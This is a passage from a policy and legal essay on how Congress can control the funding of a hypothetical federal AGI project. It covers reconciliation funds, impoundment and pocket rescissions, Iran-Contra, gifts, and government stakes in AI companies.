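Other transaction agreements don't provide money, and the purpose statute still applies to them, but they could help a project avoid limits written for ordinary contracts. For example, the 2026 law bars multiyear procurement contracts for systems worth more than $500 million unless Congress specifically provides for them. The Pentagon could argue that this limit doesn't cover other transaction agreements because they aren't procurement contracts.

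Congress is considering proposals to loosen and to tighten the rules on these agreements. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* proposes new transfer authority to move prototypes developed under them into use faster. A House bill would repeal a pilot programme that allows such agreements for prototype facilities. The programme might otherwise cover an experimental data centre.

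### Reconciliation money with loose purposes

Reconciliation laws can create large funds that last for years and have few conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence part of the 2025 reconciliation law provided $156.2 billion. The same law gave the Department of Homeland Security $10 billion to reimburse costs for activities supporting its mission "to safeguard the borders of the United States".

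The department used the $10 billion fund for salaries during the 2025 shutdown, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) recounts. When the November stopgap provided regular money, the department charged the salaries to its ordinary accounts instead, which largely refilled the fund. It used the fund again when its appropriations lapsed in February 2026. In effect, the administration had a reserve it could use whenever Congress refused regular funding and refill once Congress gave in.

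The fund also came to cover more employees. In 2025 it paid mainly law enforcement officers and the Coast Guard's military personnel. In March 2026 Trump ordered the department to pay airport security staff from funds with a "reasonable and logical nexus" to their work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Does Trump have the authority to pay TSA workers amid DHS shutdown?*. A week later he extended the order to the whole department.

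The Georgetown law professor David Super said in 2025 that using reconciliation money for Homeland Security pay appeared to be legal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Signature Tax Law Funds Political Goals During Shutdown*. He wasn't simply siding with the administration, since he had said the military payments disregarded the need for an appropriation. The legal argument is weaker for the staff added in 2026 because, as The Fulcrum pointed out, people who screen passengers for domestic flights aren't guarding the border.

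A similar fund "to support American leadership in artificial intelligence" could pay for the low case for more than a year, and it would be hard to argue that an AGI project fell outside that purpose.

Reconciliation also makes it harder to attach conditions. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim, and the bill's supporters then need 60 votes to keep it. A ban on training without an audit would be vulnerable to this objection.

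### Closing the gaps

The most direct fix is to create a single account for AI training above a set size and prohibit spending any other federal money on such training. The prohibition would have to cover reconciliation funds and money from earlier years, as the model clause does. Congress could then set the account at zero or at whatever amount it chose. With a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, most agencies would never need the account, so ordinary research could continue. An agency that unexpectedly needed to train a very large model, perhaps to defend networks, would have to wait for a new law.

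Congress could also make every research project's amount binding, including the projects it funds exactly as requested. This would make day-to-day management much harder. If a missile programme failed a test, its managers could not move the money to a better design until Congress acted. Congress could allow small changes, but it would need to limit their total. If the Pentagon could move $10 million out of each of 600 projects, it could assemble $6 billion, enough for a full year's computing in the low case.

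Congress could prohibit transfers for large training runs and leave the general transfer ceiling alone. Cutting the ceiling would do less to stop an AGI project and would make it harder for the Pentagon to respond to ordinary surprises. The Senate's 2027 defence bill, for example, includes $1.7 billion for an expected fuel shortfall, but the next shortfall may come after the bill has passed. One insider told Air & Space Forces Magazine that without reprogramming authority the Pentagon would be stuck with a year-old budget "as the world changes". Congress should also define a "denied" item to include anything it refused to fund for any department, which would settle the disagreement between GAO and the appeals court over the border wall.

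Congress could also specify that an empty or expired account never makes a different account available for the same expense. This would rule out the reasoning behind the military pay order with little disruption to normal management. Congress would still have to keep troops paid during a shutdown, but it could do so through a separate pay law, as it did in 2013.

To cover borrowed equipment, the limit would have to apply to the use of government computers as well as to spending. The Energy Department's laboratories share their supercomputers among many research teams, so they would need to record which large training runs each team carried out. This would be a modest burden, since shared supercomputers already log who uses them and for how long.

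Congress could list specific purchases in reconciliation bills instead of broad missions, or move funding for continuing work back into the annual appropriations bills. Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as one-time money in fiscal 2027. They mainly wanted to give weapons makers steadier funding, but the move would also let Congress vote on the money again the following year.

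## When the president withholds money Congress has granted

Suppose Congress agrees to fund the low-case AGI project, with $6 billion to rent computing power and $600 million for security, testing and inspection. Several doubtful senators vote for the bill only because it includes the $600 million. The president signs it, but OMB releases only the $6 billion. This cuts the project's budget by less than a tenth, but it removes most of the people who were supposed to check the project.

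A president could also withhold money that Congress had granted to a rival programme, such as a civilian laboratory working on safer kinds of AI, while the White House's own project went ahead.

An impoundment is any executive action or inaction that delays or prevents the spending of appropriated money. It can undo the bargain under which Congress agreed to pay for a project. Members who expect this may decide that they can only fund the project without safeguards or not fund it at all.

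### How the Impoundment Control Act works

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows two kinds of withholding, deferrals and rescissions. The president has to send Congress a "special message" for either one, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*.

A deferral is a temporary delay in spending, which can't run past the end of the fiscal year. The president may defer spending to provide for contingencies, to save money when needs change or an agency finds a cheaper way to work, or where another law specifically allows it. If the AGI project's data centre were six months late, OMB could lawfully defer some of the testing money, because there would be nothing to test yet. The president's view that the testers were a nuisance would not be a lawful reason to defer it.

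A rescission cancels the money permanently, and the president may propose one for any reason, including dislike of the programme. The president's message to Congress states the amount, the reasons and the likely effects. OMB then changes the apportionment so that the agency can't commit the money while Congress considers the request. Congress has 45 days, not counting long recesses, to pass a bill cancelling all or part of the money. If it doesn't, the president must release the money and may not propose the same rescission again. GAO reviews each message, and the Comptroller General can sue if the president keeps holding the money.

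Senate debate on a rescission bill is limited, so opponents can't filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. The doubtful senators could therefore trade their votes for the testing money, and a month later the majority could lawfully cancel that money without their votes.

GAO also doesn't count "programmatic delays" as impoundments. In these, an agency is trying to spend the money but ordinary obstacles hold it up. OMB director Russell Vought used the same label for the administration's funding freezes of early 2025, according to The Conference Board's *The Administration's View on Impoundment*. If a testing office never finished hiring its staff, the failure might look like a programmatic delay for a long time.

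### Nixon and *Train v. City of New York*

Earlier presidents had sometimes declined to spend appropriated money, but Richard Nixon withheld far more, and from domestic programmes that Congress plainly wanted. He argued that Congress had no process for comparing total spending with total revenue, so the president had to hold spending down. The criticism was fair at the time, and Congress responded in the 1974 law by creating a congressional budget process as well as limiting impoundment.

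The best-known case is *Train v. City of New York* (1975). In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto of a water pollution law that provided up to $11 billion over two years to help cities build sewage treatment works. Nixon told the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to allot only $5 billion of it to the states. New York City sued, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had to allot the full amount.

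In *Train*, the Court decided only what the water pollution law required, not whether a president has a constitutional power to impound. The case is more useful as a lesson in drafting spending bills. The law's wording, that the sums "shall be allotted", left the agency little room for choice. A bill that merely made $600 million "available" for testing AI models would leave more room.

The 1974 Act originally let presidents defer money for policy reasons unless one house of Congress objected. *Chadha* ended one-house vetoes in 1983, so one house could no longer block a deferral. President Reagan went on deferring money, including for four housing programmes. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that without the veto, the president no longer had the power to make these deferrals. Congress added the current ban on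 policy deferrals to the Act the same year.

### The administration's case for impoundment

Trump and Vought both say the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional. Mark Paoletta and Daniel Shapiro made the argument at length in *The President's Constitutional Power of Impoundment* (2024), which they wrote for a think tank that Vought founded. Paoletta became OMB's general counsel the next year.

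The case for letting presidents withhold money rests partly on history. In 1803 Thomas Jefferson told Congress that he had not spent $50,000 it had provided for gunboats on the Mississippi, because relations there had become peaceful. In 1949 Congress gave the Air Force more than Harry Truman had requested, and he refused to spend about $735 million of it. Presidents of both parties withheld money in this way for well over a century, and courts often treat long practice that Congress has tolerated as evidence of what the Constitution allows.

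The administration also sees an appropriation as a ceiling, since the Appropriations Clause does not require the president to spend the full amount. When a congressman asked Vought in April 2026 whether the Constitution gives Congress the power of the purse, he replied that it lets Congress "set the limit", according to Talking Points Memo's *Vought Still Thinks Trump Admin Doesn’t Have to Listen to How Congress* (2026). This view has some intuitive appeal, since making an agency spend $100 million on a laboratory it can build for $80 million would waste $20 million.

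The last argument rests on executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. He has to carry out many laws at once and may find that spending on one gets in the way of another. The argument is strongest in defence, where it seems odd for Congress to make the commander in chief buy a weapon he considers useless or dangerous. With an AGI project, Congress might pay for inspectors from 20 outside organisations to enter a site that foreign spies were trying to penetrate, and the president would have a serious reason to withhold the money until the inspectors had been vetted.

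### The reply from text, history and precedent

The historical examples are weaker precedents than they look. Congress had authorised Jefferson to spend up to $50,000 on up to 15 gunboats, so he was using discretion it had given him, and a year later he told Congress he was going ahead. Truman's refusal is a stronger precedent. But Congress stopped tolerating the practice in 1974, when the Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 401 to 6, so presidents can't easily rely on its earlier acquiescence now.

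An appropriation is also a law, and its wording determines whether it sets a maximum. In the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“Pocket Rescissions” Are Illegal*, Georgetown law professor David Super points to a research programme at the National Institutes of Health for which Congress provided "not less than $430,956,000". An official who spent only half that amount would be breaking the law. In the case of the cheap laboratory, the Act already lets a president defer money for efficiency and then ask Congress to cancel what is left over.

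The courts have given the executive power argument little support. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court upheld an order making the postmaster general pay mail contractors a sum Congress had told him to pay, and rejected the idea that a duty to execute the laws includes a power to stop their execution. William Rehnquist, then a lawyer in Nixon's Justice Department and later chief justice, wrote in a 1969 memo that a broad power to refuse to spend was "supported by neither reason nor precedent". Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a Supreme Court justice, cited the memo in 2013 and treated the limits on impoundment as binding on the president.

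In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down, by 6–3, a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending soon after signing them. If Congress can't give a president that power by statute, it would be strange for the president to already have a broader version of it.

The critics have a much better argument on domestic spending. Their case is less certain for weapons and military operations, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on the constitutionality of the 1974 Act and some justices may see the commander in chief's role differently. An AGI project inside the Pentagon would fall in this less certain area.

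The White House's own ceiling theory would count against it if it kept paying for an AGI project after Congress had cut off the money. Vought conceded at the same hearing that the administration "can't spend $1 that you haven't appropriated".

### Freezes, GAO findings and the Rescissions Act

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days, and OMB soon told agencies to pause many other grants and loans. In March the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave in place a judge's order concerning nearly $2 billion in foreign aid, without explaining why.

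In May 2025 GAO found that the Transportation Department had illegally held up a $5 billion programme for electric-vehicle chargers. Congress had told the department to divide the money among the states by formula, but the department stopped approving the states' plans while it rewrote its guidance. An AGI project's managers could block testing in a similar way, by reviewing the test plans indefinitely. That summer GAO reached similar conclusions about money for museums and libraries, the Head Start preschool programme and the National Institutes of Health.

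GAO's decisions do not bind the executive branch, and Vought told Congress that the office is "typically wrong" and "very partisan". Republicans often cite its 2021 decision to accept President Biden's pause in building the border wall as a programmatic delay. During the first Trump administration, GAO found against OMB for holding up $214 million in military aid to Ukraine in 2019 for policy reasons.

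In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid and public broadcasting, after Republicans used the Impoundment Control Act's fast procedure. This was the first time since 1992 that a president had got a rescission bill through Congress under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). A $15 billion package had failed in the Senate in 2018 after two Republicans voted against it.

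The 2025 cancellation was lawful impoundment, and anyone negotiating an AGI bill should take that kind at least as seriously as the unlawful kind. A bill that needed only one party's votes took away the federal money that public broadcasting had kept through decades of spending deals requiring votes from both parties.

### The pocket rescission of August 2025

In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before the agency can use it, as GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) describes. The money lapses without Congress's agreement if Congress fails to act in the few days left, and on the administration's theory even a vote against the request would not free the money.

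On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire at the end of September. The request was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to the Associated Press (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved*).

The legal dispute is about one sentence of the Act, which says that money the president proposes to cancel "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress passes a rescission bill within the 45 days. GAO reads this as a command with a single exception. Money that expires while OMB is holding it can't be made available, so under GAO's reading OMB has to release the money early enough for the agency to use it sensibly.

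OMB replies that the Act gives it 45 days and doesn't mention an earlier deadline. Its best evidence is the section on deferrals, where Congress expressly barred presidents from holding money past the end of the fiscal year. The section on rescissions has no such bar, and OMB infers that Congress left it out on purpose. In September 2025, a federal district judge, Amir Ali, appeared to take a third view, that a rescission message gives the president no power to hold money at all.

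Suppose the $600 million for testing expires on 30 September and the agency needs 20 days to sign its contracts. The president sends a rescission message on 1 September, and Congress does nothing.

| Reading of the Act | How long OMB may hold the money | What happens to the testing |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | 45 days, which runs past 30 September | The money expires and the testing never starts |
| GAO | Until about 10 September | The agency signs its contracts just in time |
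| Judge Ali | Not at all, unless Congress votes to cancel it | The agency signs when it is ready |

Judge Ali's reading fits poorly with past practice, since presidents of both parties have held money while Congress considered their requests. OMB's inference from the deferral section is grammatically reasonable, but it implies that Congress let presidents cancel spending on their own every September in a law it passed almost unanimously to stop them from doing so. Super adds that the president must send a message whenever he decides that money should be cancelled, so a president who decides in spring and waits until autumn to send it has already broken the Act.

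GAO also argues that OMB's reading would make the Act unconstitutional for the same reason the law in *Clinton* was. The administration answers that the president isn't repealing anything, because the money lapses on a date Congress chose.

### What the courts decided in 2025

Nonprofit groups that received foreign aid grants sued over the freeze in February 2025. In March, Judge Ali ordered the administration to make all of the aid available. On 28 August, the D.C. Circuit threw out part of that order in *Global Health Council v. Trump*.

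The appeals court said that the groups' constitutional claims were really claims about statutes, and that private groups couldn't use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the Impoundment Control Act. Congress had authorized the Comptroller General to sue under the latter act, and the court took this to exclude everyone else. It did not decide whether private groups could sue to enforce the appropriations law that provided the money. Trump sent the $4.9 billion message within hours of the ruling.

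The groups went back to Judge Ali and relied on the appropriations law. On 3 September he ordered the administration to commit about $10 billion in expiring aid, including the money in the message. The administration asked the Supreme Court to pause the part of the order covering roughly $4 billion, and the Court did so on 26 September, apparently by 6–3. The money expired four days later.

In a very short explanation, the Court said that the government had "made a sufficient showing", at an early stage of the case, that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups from suing, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The Court added that its order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits", as quoted in Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

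So the Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, whether the president has constitutional power to impound funds, or whether the 1974 Act is valid. The administration had relied on that Act, though elsewhere it calls the Act unconstitutional.

The suggestion that the groups couldn't sue is debatable. The Act disclaims any effect on the claims or defences of parties to litigation over an impoundment. This seems to leave private lawsuits where they were before 1974, when cities and states were winning them. But the Comptroller General must wait 25 days after notifying Congress before suing, and it would be a little odd for Congress to impose that wait on its own officer while letting anyone else sue immediately.

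The law professor Carolyn Shapiro argues in *Shadow overruling* that the order effectively gave the president the cancellation power that *Clinton* had forbidden, at least for foreign aid. Shapiro isn't neutral, since she represents employees of the closed aid agency in another case, but her practical point is hard to dispute. An administration can freeze money, drag out the litigation and ask Congress to cancel the money in the last weeks of the fiscal year. Even if the administration eventually loses, a court may not be able to restore money that has expired.

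### The pocket rescission of September 2026

In June 2026 Hal Duncan, Trump's nominee for deputy director of OMB, told senators he couldn't promise that the administration would avoid pocket rescissions (Scholtes, 2026, *OMB nominee ‘can’t commit’ to forgoing ‘pocket rescissions’*). On the night of Friday 25 September, Trump sent Congress one for about $810 million. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House had already gone home until after the November election.

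This time the message covered domestic spending. The largest part, about $567 million, was for refugee resettlement programmes, which the White House said were no longer necessary because illegal border crossings had fallen. The message also covered education grants for migrant families and almost all of the year's money for housing counselling.

GAO responded on 29 September with decision B-338788, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026). It found that the message did not allow the president to hold the money past the end of the fiscal year, and said this was true "regardless of size". Vought dismissed the decision as the work of a "hyper partisan" office.

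At least three lawsuits followed within days, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). Seven states, including California and Michigan, sued in San Francisco's federal district court. An association of education grant recipients sued in Washington over $24.9 million. The National Urban League and nine other housing groups sued over $56.1 million of the $57.5 million Congress had provided for housing counselling.

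The housing groups got a result first, late on 30 September, when Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline hours before the money would have expired. She wrote that she was "not presently in a position to grant or deny" the groups' wider request, but did not want them to lose the money while she considered it (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government objected that a court can't override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). As of 5 December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether a pocket rescission is legal.

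Judge Cobb's order shows that a plaintiff who moves quickly can at least keep the money from lapsing. The housing groups also made an argument that doesn't depend on the Impoundment Control Act. In the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they allege that the administration cancelled the grants to punish them for their views, which would violate the First Amendment. An AI safety organisation that lost a testing contract after criticising the president's project could make the same claim if it had evidence of the motive.

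The timing has also weakened the administration's 2025 argument to the Supreme Court that the Act set up a "complex scheme of interbranch dialogue" that private lawsuits would disrupt. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* points out that the president can hardly have wanted a dialogue when he wrote to the House while it was away. It also says that OMB had been holding the money for months before telling Congress, which would itself be a violation.

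### Would the foreign affairs reasoning cover an AGI project?

The Supreme Court's 2025 order relied on foreign affairs only when it compared the harm to each side. How well that reasoning applies to an AGI project depends on what Congress granted the money for.

Money for joint model tests with British and Japanese laboratories, or for checking that China was keeping to an AI agreement, would closely resemble foreign aid. The president would argue that a court was forcing him to deal with foreign governments against his own policy. In 2025 Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, answered that presidents have to accept this when Congress makes the spending decisions. The majority ruled the other way, and would probably do so again on those facts.

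Paying American inspectors to check a data centre in Texas has much less to do with diplomacy. The president's lawyers would say that AGI is a race with China and that anything that slows the project harms the country abroad. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess such claims. But almost any domestic programme, including schools and power lines, affects the country's strength relative to China, so a court that accepted the argument would have no obvious way to limit it. A grant to a university for research on controlling AI would have even less to do with foreign affairs.

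The harm on the other side would also be different. An aid group that loses a grant can sometimes recover if the money comes back a year later. But if a 100-day training run finishes without its safety tests, a court can no longer order that the model be tested before it is finished. Most of this harm would fall on the public, however, while the plaintiff would be a testing company suing over a lost contract.

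Foreign affairs may matter less, though, because the other half of the order did not depend on them. If the Act prevents private groups from suing, it does so whether the money is for testing, refugees or housing. The 2026 cases are therefore a better guide for an AGI project than the 2025 one. They will probably show whether judges keep the money available when there is no foreign affairs argument, and whether groups can sue under the appropriations law instead.

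Congress can make it harder for the president to withhold money when it drafts the bill. The Act includes a disclaimer that it does not affect laws requiring an agency to commit money. The Congressional Research Service thought this disclaimer probably didn't cover the foreign aid in the 2025 message, whereas Super reads appropriations laws in general as commands to spend. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing in the bill that the agency "shall obligate not less than" $600 million for testing by a given date.

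### Repairs that Congress is considering

The 2026 message annoyed some Republicans as well as Democrats. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that members were "already looking at language" against pocket rescissions for the fiscal 2027 spending bills, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026). Mike Rounds compared the practice to a line-item veto. Lisa Murkowski wanted to look at the 1974 Act itself and said that "Congress needs to save ourselves" rather than just hope for a good court ruling.

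The simplest repair is to ban pocket rescissions. Moderate House Democrats introduced a bill on 9 October that would do this, as Political Wire's *Moderate Democrats Propose Banning Pocket Rescissions* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service lists gentler ways to amend the Act. Congress could forbid rescission messages late in the fiscal year, or treat money in a message as already committed, so that it couldn't expire.

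Representative Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires, which for one-year money means by 2 July. This would have saved the housing grants. It would do less for AI testing, because OMB could still hold the money for nine months, long enough for two 100-day training runs. The 1974 Act already forbids holding money that long for policy reasons, but it has done little to stop OMB recently.

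An AGI bill would need earlier dates, tied to the project's own schedule. Congress's fiscal 2026 laws already required agencies to send out grants for a few programmes by a fixed date. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), such provisions helped some programmes at times, but the administration moved on to programmes that lacked them and frequently ignored instructions that appeared only in committee reports. The think tank wants government-wide rules that are written into law and that courts can enforce.

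Congress could also let the money last longer. After OMB held up the Ukraine aid in 2019, about $35 million was still uncommitted when the fiscal year ended, and Congress gave the Pentagon another year to use it. If testing money lasted two years, a message sent in the first September would run out with most of a year left to spend the money, and the president couldn't send it again. He could still wait for the second September. No-year money would avoid this because it never expires. The usual objection is that Congress gives up its annual vote, but that matters little for a few hundred million dollars spent on inspectors. An agency could still never spend the money, so no-year funding works best with a release date.

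None of these repairs is law, and enacting any of them would require the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, defended the 2026 cuts and said he was glad that Vought was making them. Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Republicans would vote for limits they had blocked before. The best opportunity is probably a spending bill that the White House needs, such as the replacement for the stopgap that expires on 11 December.

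For an AGI project, Congress has another option that doesn't depend on who is right about impoundment. It could make the money the president wants depend on the money he doesn't:

> The agency may not obligate more than $10 for computing power for each $1 it has obligated for independent testing and inspection.

If OMB released only $60 million for testing, the project could commit only $600 million for computing, which would rent half a gigawatt for about five weeks. The president could still withhold the testing money, but that would hold back the project's computing money too. Even someone who thinks every appropriation is just a ceiling has to accept this clause, because it lowers the ceiling. The clause would need the same broad wording as the model clause, or the agency would pay for the extra computing from another account. It would also have to specify who chooses the testers, or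 the agency could give the money to a friendly contractor.

Congress could also put part of the testing money in GAO's own budget. OMB doesn't apportion money for the legislative branch, so the White House couldn't withhold that money. It could still refuse GAO's auditors entry to the data centre, so the limit on computing money would have to apply until they got in.

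## Money that does not come from an appropriation

The controls described so far depend on the president needing federal money, but private investors already pay for the most capable AI systems. A president who wanted AGI could wait for a company to train the model at its shareholders' expense. He could then take control of the model, the company, or the terms on which the government uses its products. Congress could not prevent this by refusing requests for AGI money.

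Private funding is now large enough to make this a serious objection. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It was also selling $26 billion of shares privately, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Together, those sums would pay for the middle-case project for about 18 months. The high-case project would cost $364 billion a year, but the Congressional Research Service expects AI investment in 2026 to exceed $1 trillion worldwide, including nearly $600 billion in the United States, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

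But the president doesn't control any of this money. Much of it pays for serving customers rather than training models, and investors would probably stop providing it if a company became a government laboratory with nothing to sell. The objection therefore depends on how easily a president can gain control of private resources.

### What happens to money the government receives

The miscellaneous receipts statute, which dates from 1849, requires any official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable", unless another law makes an exception. The money can then be withdrawn only through an appropriation. A related rule forbids agencies to augment their appropriations from outside sources unless a law permits it, so the amount Congress provides also limits the programme's size.

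Government lawyers have applied the statute strictly. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that if an undercover FBI agent won a hand in an illegal card game, the winnings had to go to the Treasury. Congress later passed a law that lets the FBI use such proceeds to pay for the operation.

An agency can't avoid the statute by having someone else hold the money. In the 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration waived some landing fees at Dulles Airport, near Washington, for airlines that paid into a separate trust fund, which then bought buses for the airport. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the payments were public money and that the agency had added $3 million to its budget without Congress's approval. The Justice Department similarly treats money as received if the agency could have taken it and still decides how to spend it.

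If an executive AGI project sold $12 billion of AI subscriptions a year, enough to rent a gigawatt of computing power, all of that income would go to the Treasury unless a law let the project keep it. The White House could try to avoid this by having a contractor own the model, sell access to it and spend the income on more computing. A court might still treat the income as public money if the agency running the project decided how it was spent, but it would probably belong to the contractor if the contractor decided.

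Congress can fund an agency without a yearly vote, and the arrangement can last indefinitely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, takes its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. Lenders argued that this violated the Appropriations Clause, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that "authorizes expenditures from a specified source of public money for designated ...". In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that this definition would let an agency draw as much as it wanted from a named source "until the end of time".

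A short clause letting an AGI project keep its sales income would therefore probably be constitutional. The clause would let the project grow without another vote in Congress, though it might look like routine bookkeeping.

Standing funding is less useful for protecting an office the president dislikes. In 2025 Russell Vought, then the consumer bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. If Congress set up a similar fund for AI inspectors, it should make the payments automatic.

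### Iran-Contra

In the 1980s the Reagan administration used outside money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, despite limits set by Congress. Congress had passed these limits, known as the Boland Amendments after Representative Edward Boland, from 1982 onward. The strictest, from October 1984, banned the use of money available to the CIA, the Pentagon or any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" to support the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly.

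Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, continued the support. The administration's defenders argued that the council wasn't an intelligence agency and that the limit covered appropriated money but not contributions. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million. Fundraisers working with Oliver North, a council aide, collected about $10 million from private donors, though less than half of it reached the Contras. North and his colleagues also secretly sold American missiles to Iran, partly to free hostages in Lebanon, and sent some of the profits to the Contras. Much of the money went through "the Enterprise", a network of private companies and Swiss bank accounts.

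Congress did not discover the operation through the budget. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American on board. A Lebanese magazine exposed the missile sales a month later.

A joint House and Senate committee concluded in 1987 that Congress's control over spending "cannot legally be evaded through use of gifts or donations". It accepted that the president could urge other countries to give money directly to the Contras, but said officials could not collect the money and direct its use through a private body that was really part of the government.

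The people responsible mostly escaped punishment. Juries convicted North and his superior, John Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because their testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials in 1992. Nobody was convicted of breaking the Boland Amendments, which carried no criminal penalties.

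The Enterprise took in about $48 million altogether. At the prices assumed earlier, that would rent half a gigawatt of computing power for three days, so nobody could run a large AGI project on secret donations of this kind. The wording of the limit is more relevant, because it listed certain agencies, so White House staff could claim that it didn't apply to them. A limit on AGI should name the Executive Office of the President and cover any money that an official controls.

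### Tests for private help

Zachary Price argues that Congress can limit the presidential powers that need resources, and his theory also applies to outside money. A president can take free advice on whom to pardon, but he could use private money to train an AGI model only as the law allows.

Under the theory, legal limits on government spending also apply to money from any source once the president can decide how it is spent. Finally, courts should be suspicious when a company helps the government as part of a deal to avoid penalties. Congress created those penalties to make companies obey particular laws, and using them to obtain free computing would expand the government beyond what Congress had paid for.

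These tests fit Iran-Contra and the Dulles case well, but no court has adopted the whole theory. The tests are also hard to apply to informal influence. If the president calls a company's chief executive and suggests a training run, and the company pays for it, it is unclear whether the president controls the money.

### Gifts and free services

In 1877 Congress adjourned without funding the army beyond June, and President Rutherford Hayes asked whether private contributions could pay the soldiers. The attorney general advised against it because the government could not spend money given to the Treasury without an appropriation, and direct payments to the soldiers would leave it morally obliged to repay the donors.

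In October 2025, the Pentagon accepted $130 million from a private donor for military pay, which it was also funding with research money. It relied on a gift law that mainly covers institutions such as schools, hospitals and museums, along with help for wounded troops and military families. It is doubtful that the law covers ordinary salaries. For an AGI project, a gift of that size would rent half a gigawatt of computing capacity for eight days.

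An agency needs legal authority to accept and use gifts, and the laws differ on whether Congress must approve the spending. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Congress created an account for contributions to the Pentagon. American allies paid in about $48 billion in cash, and the Pentagon could spend only what Congress appropriated from the account. The Energy Department's gift law lets the energy secretary spend donated money on the department's work without a further vote by Congress, so a wealthy supporter could give money directly to the Genesis Mission.

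A company could also donate chips. The law behind the Pentagon's contributions account lets the department use donated property without specific permission from Congress, unless this would break a limit that applies to the programme. The Pentagon could therefore perhaps train a model on donated chips if Congress had merely declined to fund an AGI project, but not if Congress had banned the training. This is another reason to prefer a ban over merely declining to fund the project.

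Companies can also provide services for free. In 2025 several law firms promised free legal work for causes the administration favoured, after it threatened their security clearances and their clients' government contracts. Some firms also worked without charge for the Commerce Department. The Antideficiency Act allows work that is truly unpaid, but the administration dropped its threats against these firms in return for their work.

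AI companies may be able to offer their help as a discount instead of a gift. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1. Discounts are generally legal, and companies often use them to win customers. But a company that trained a model to the government's design for $1 would be paying for a public project with its own money. Congress could require agencies to count AI services at their market price toward a spending cap.

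A company can't normally pay the project's staff, because it is a crime for an outsider to supplement a federal employee's salary for government work, though the law exempts some temporary and unpaid employees.

### Government shares in AI companies

In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. The money came from grants that Congress had already funded to expand American chip production, so the deal was a new use of an appropriation. The administration asked for shares in return for grants that Intel had mostly expected to receive without giving up equity. Congress could prevent similar deals by prohibiting the use of grant money to buy shares.

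The government has since discussed taking stakes in the AI companies themselves. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and told reporters a partnership would be "a beautiful thing". In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to government funds. As of that month, nobody had released details of the administration's talks with the companies.

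Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 5% stake would be worth $87.5 billion, more than the middle case costs in a year. But any dividends, and the proceeds if the government sold the shares, would go to the Treasury. The White House could not spend either on an AGI project without an appropriation.

The votes attached to the shares could be more useful to a president than the money. A government with enough votes could help choose a company's directors, who choose its chief executive, and voting costs almost nothing. A 5% stake wouldn't decide many votes by itself, but the president could also use contracts and export licences to put pressure on the company. If he tried to take over a whole company and run it as part of the government, he would also face the Government Corporation Control Act, which lets an agency acquire a corporation to act as a federal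 agency only if a law specifically authorises it.

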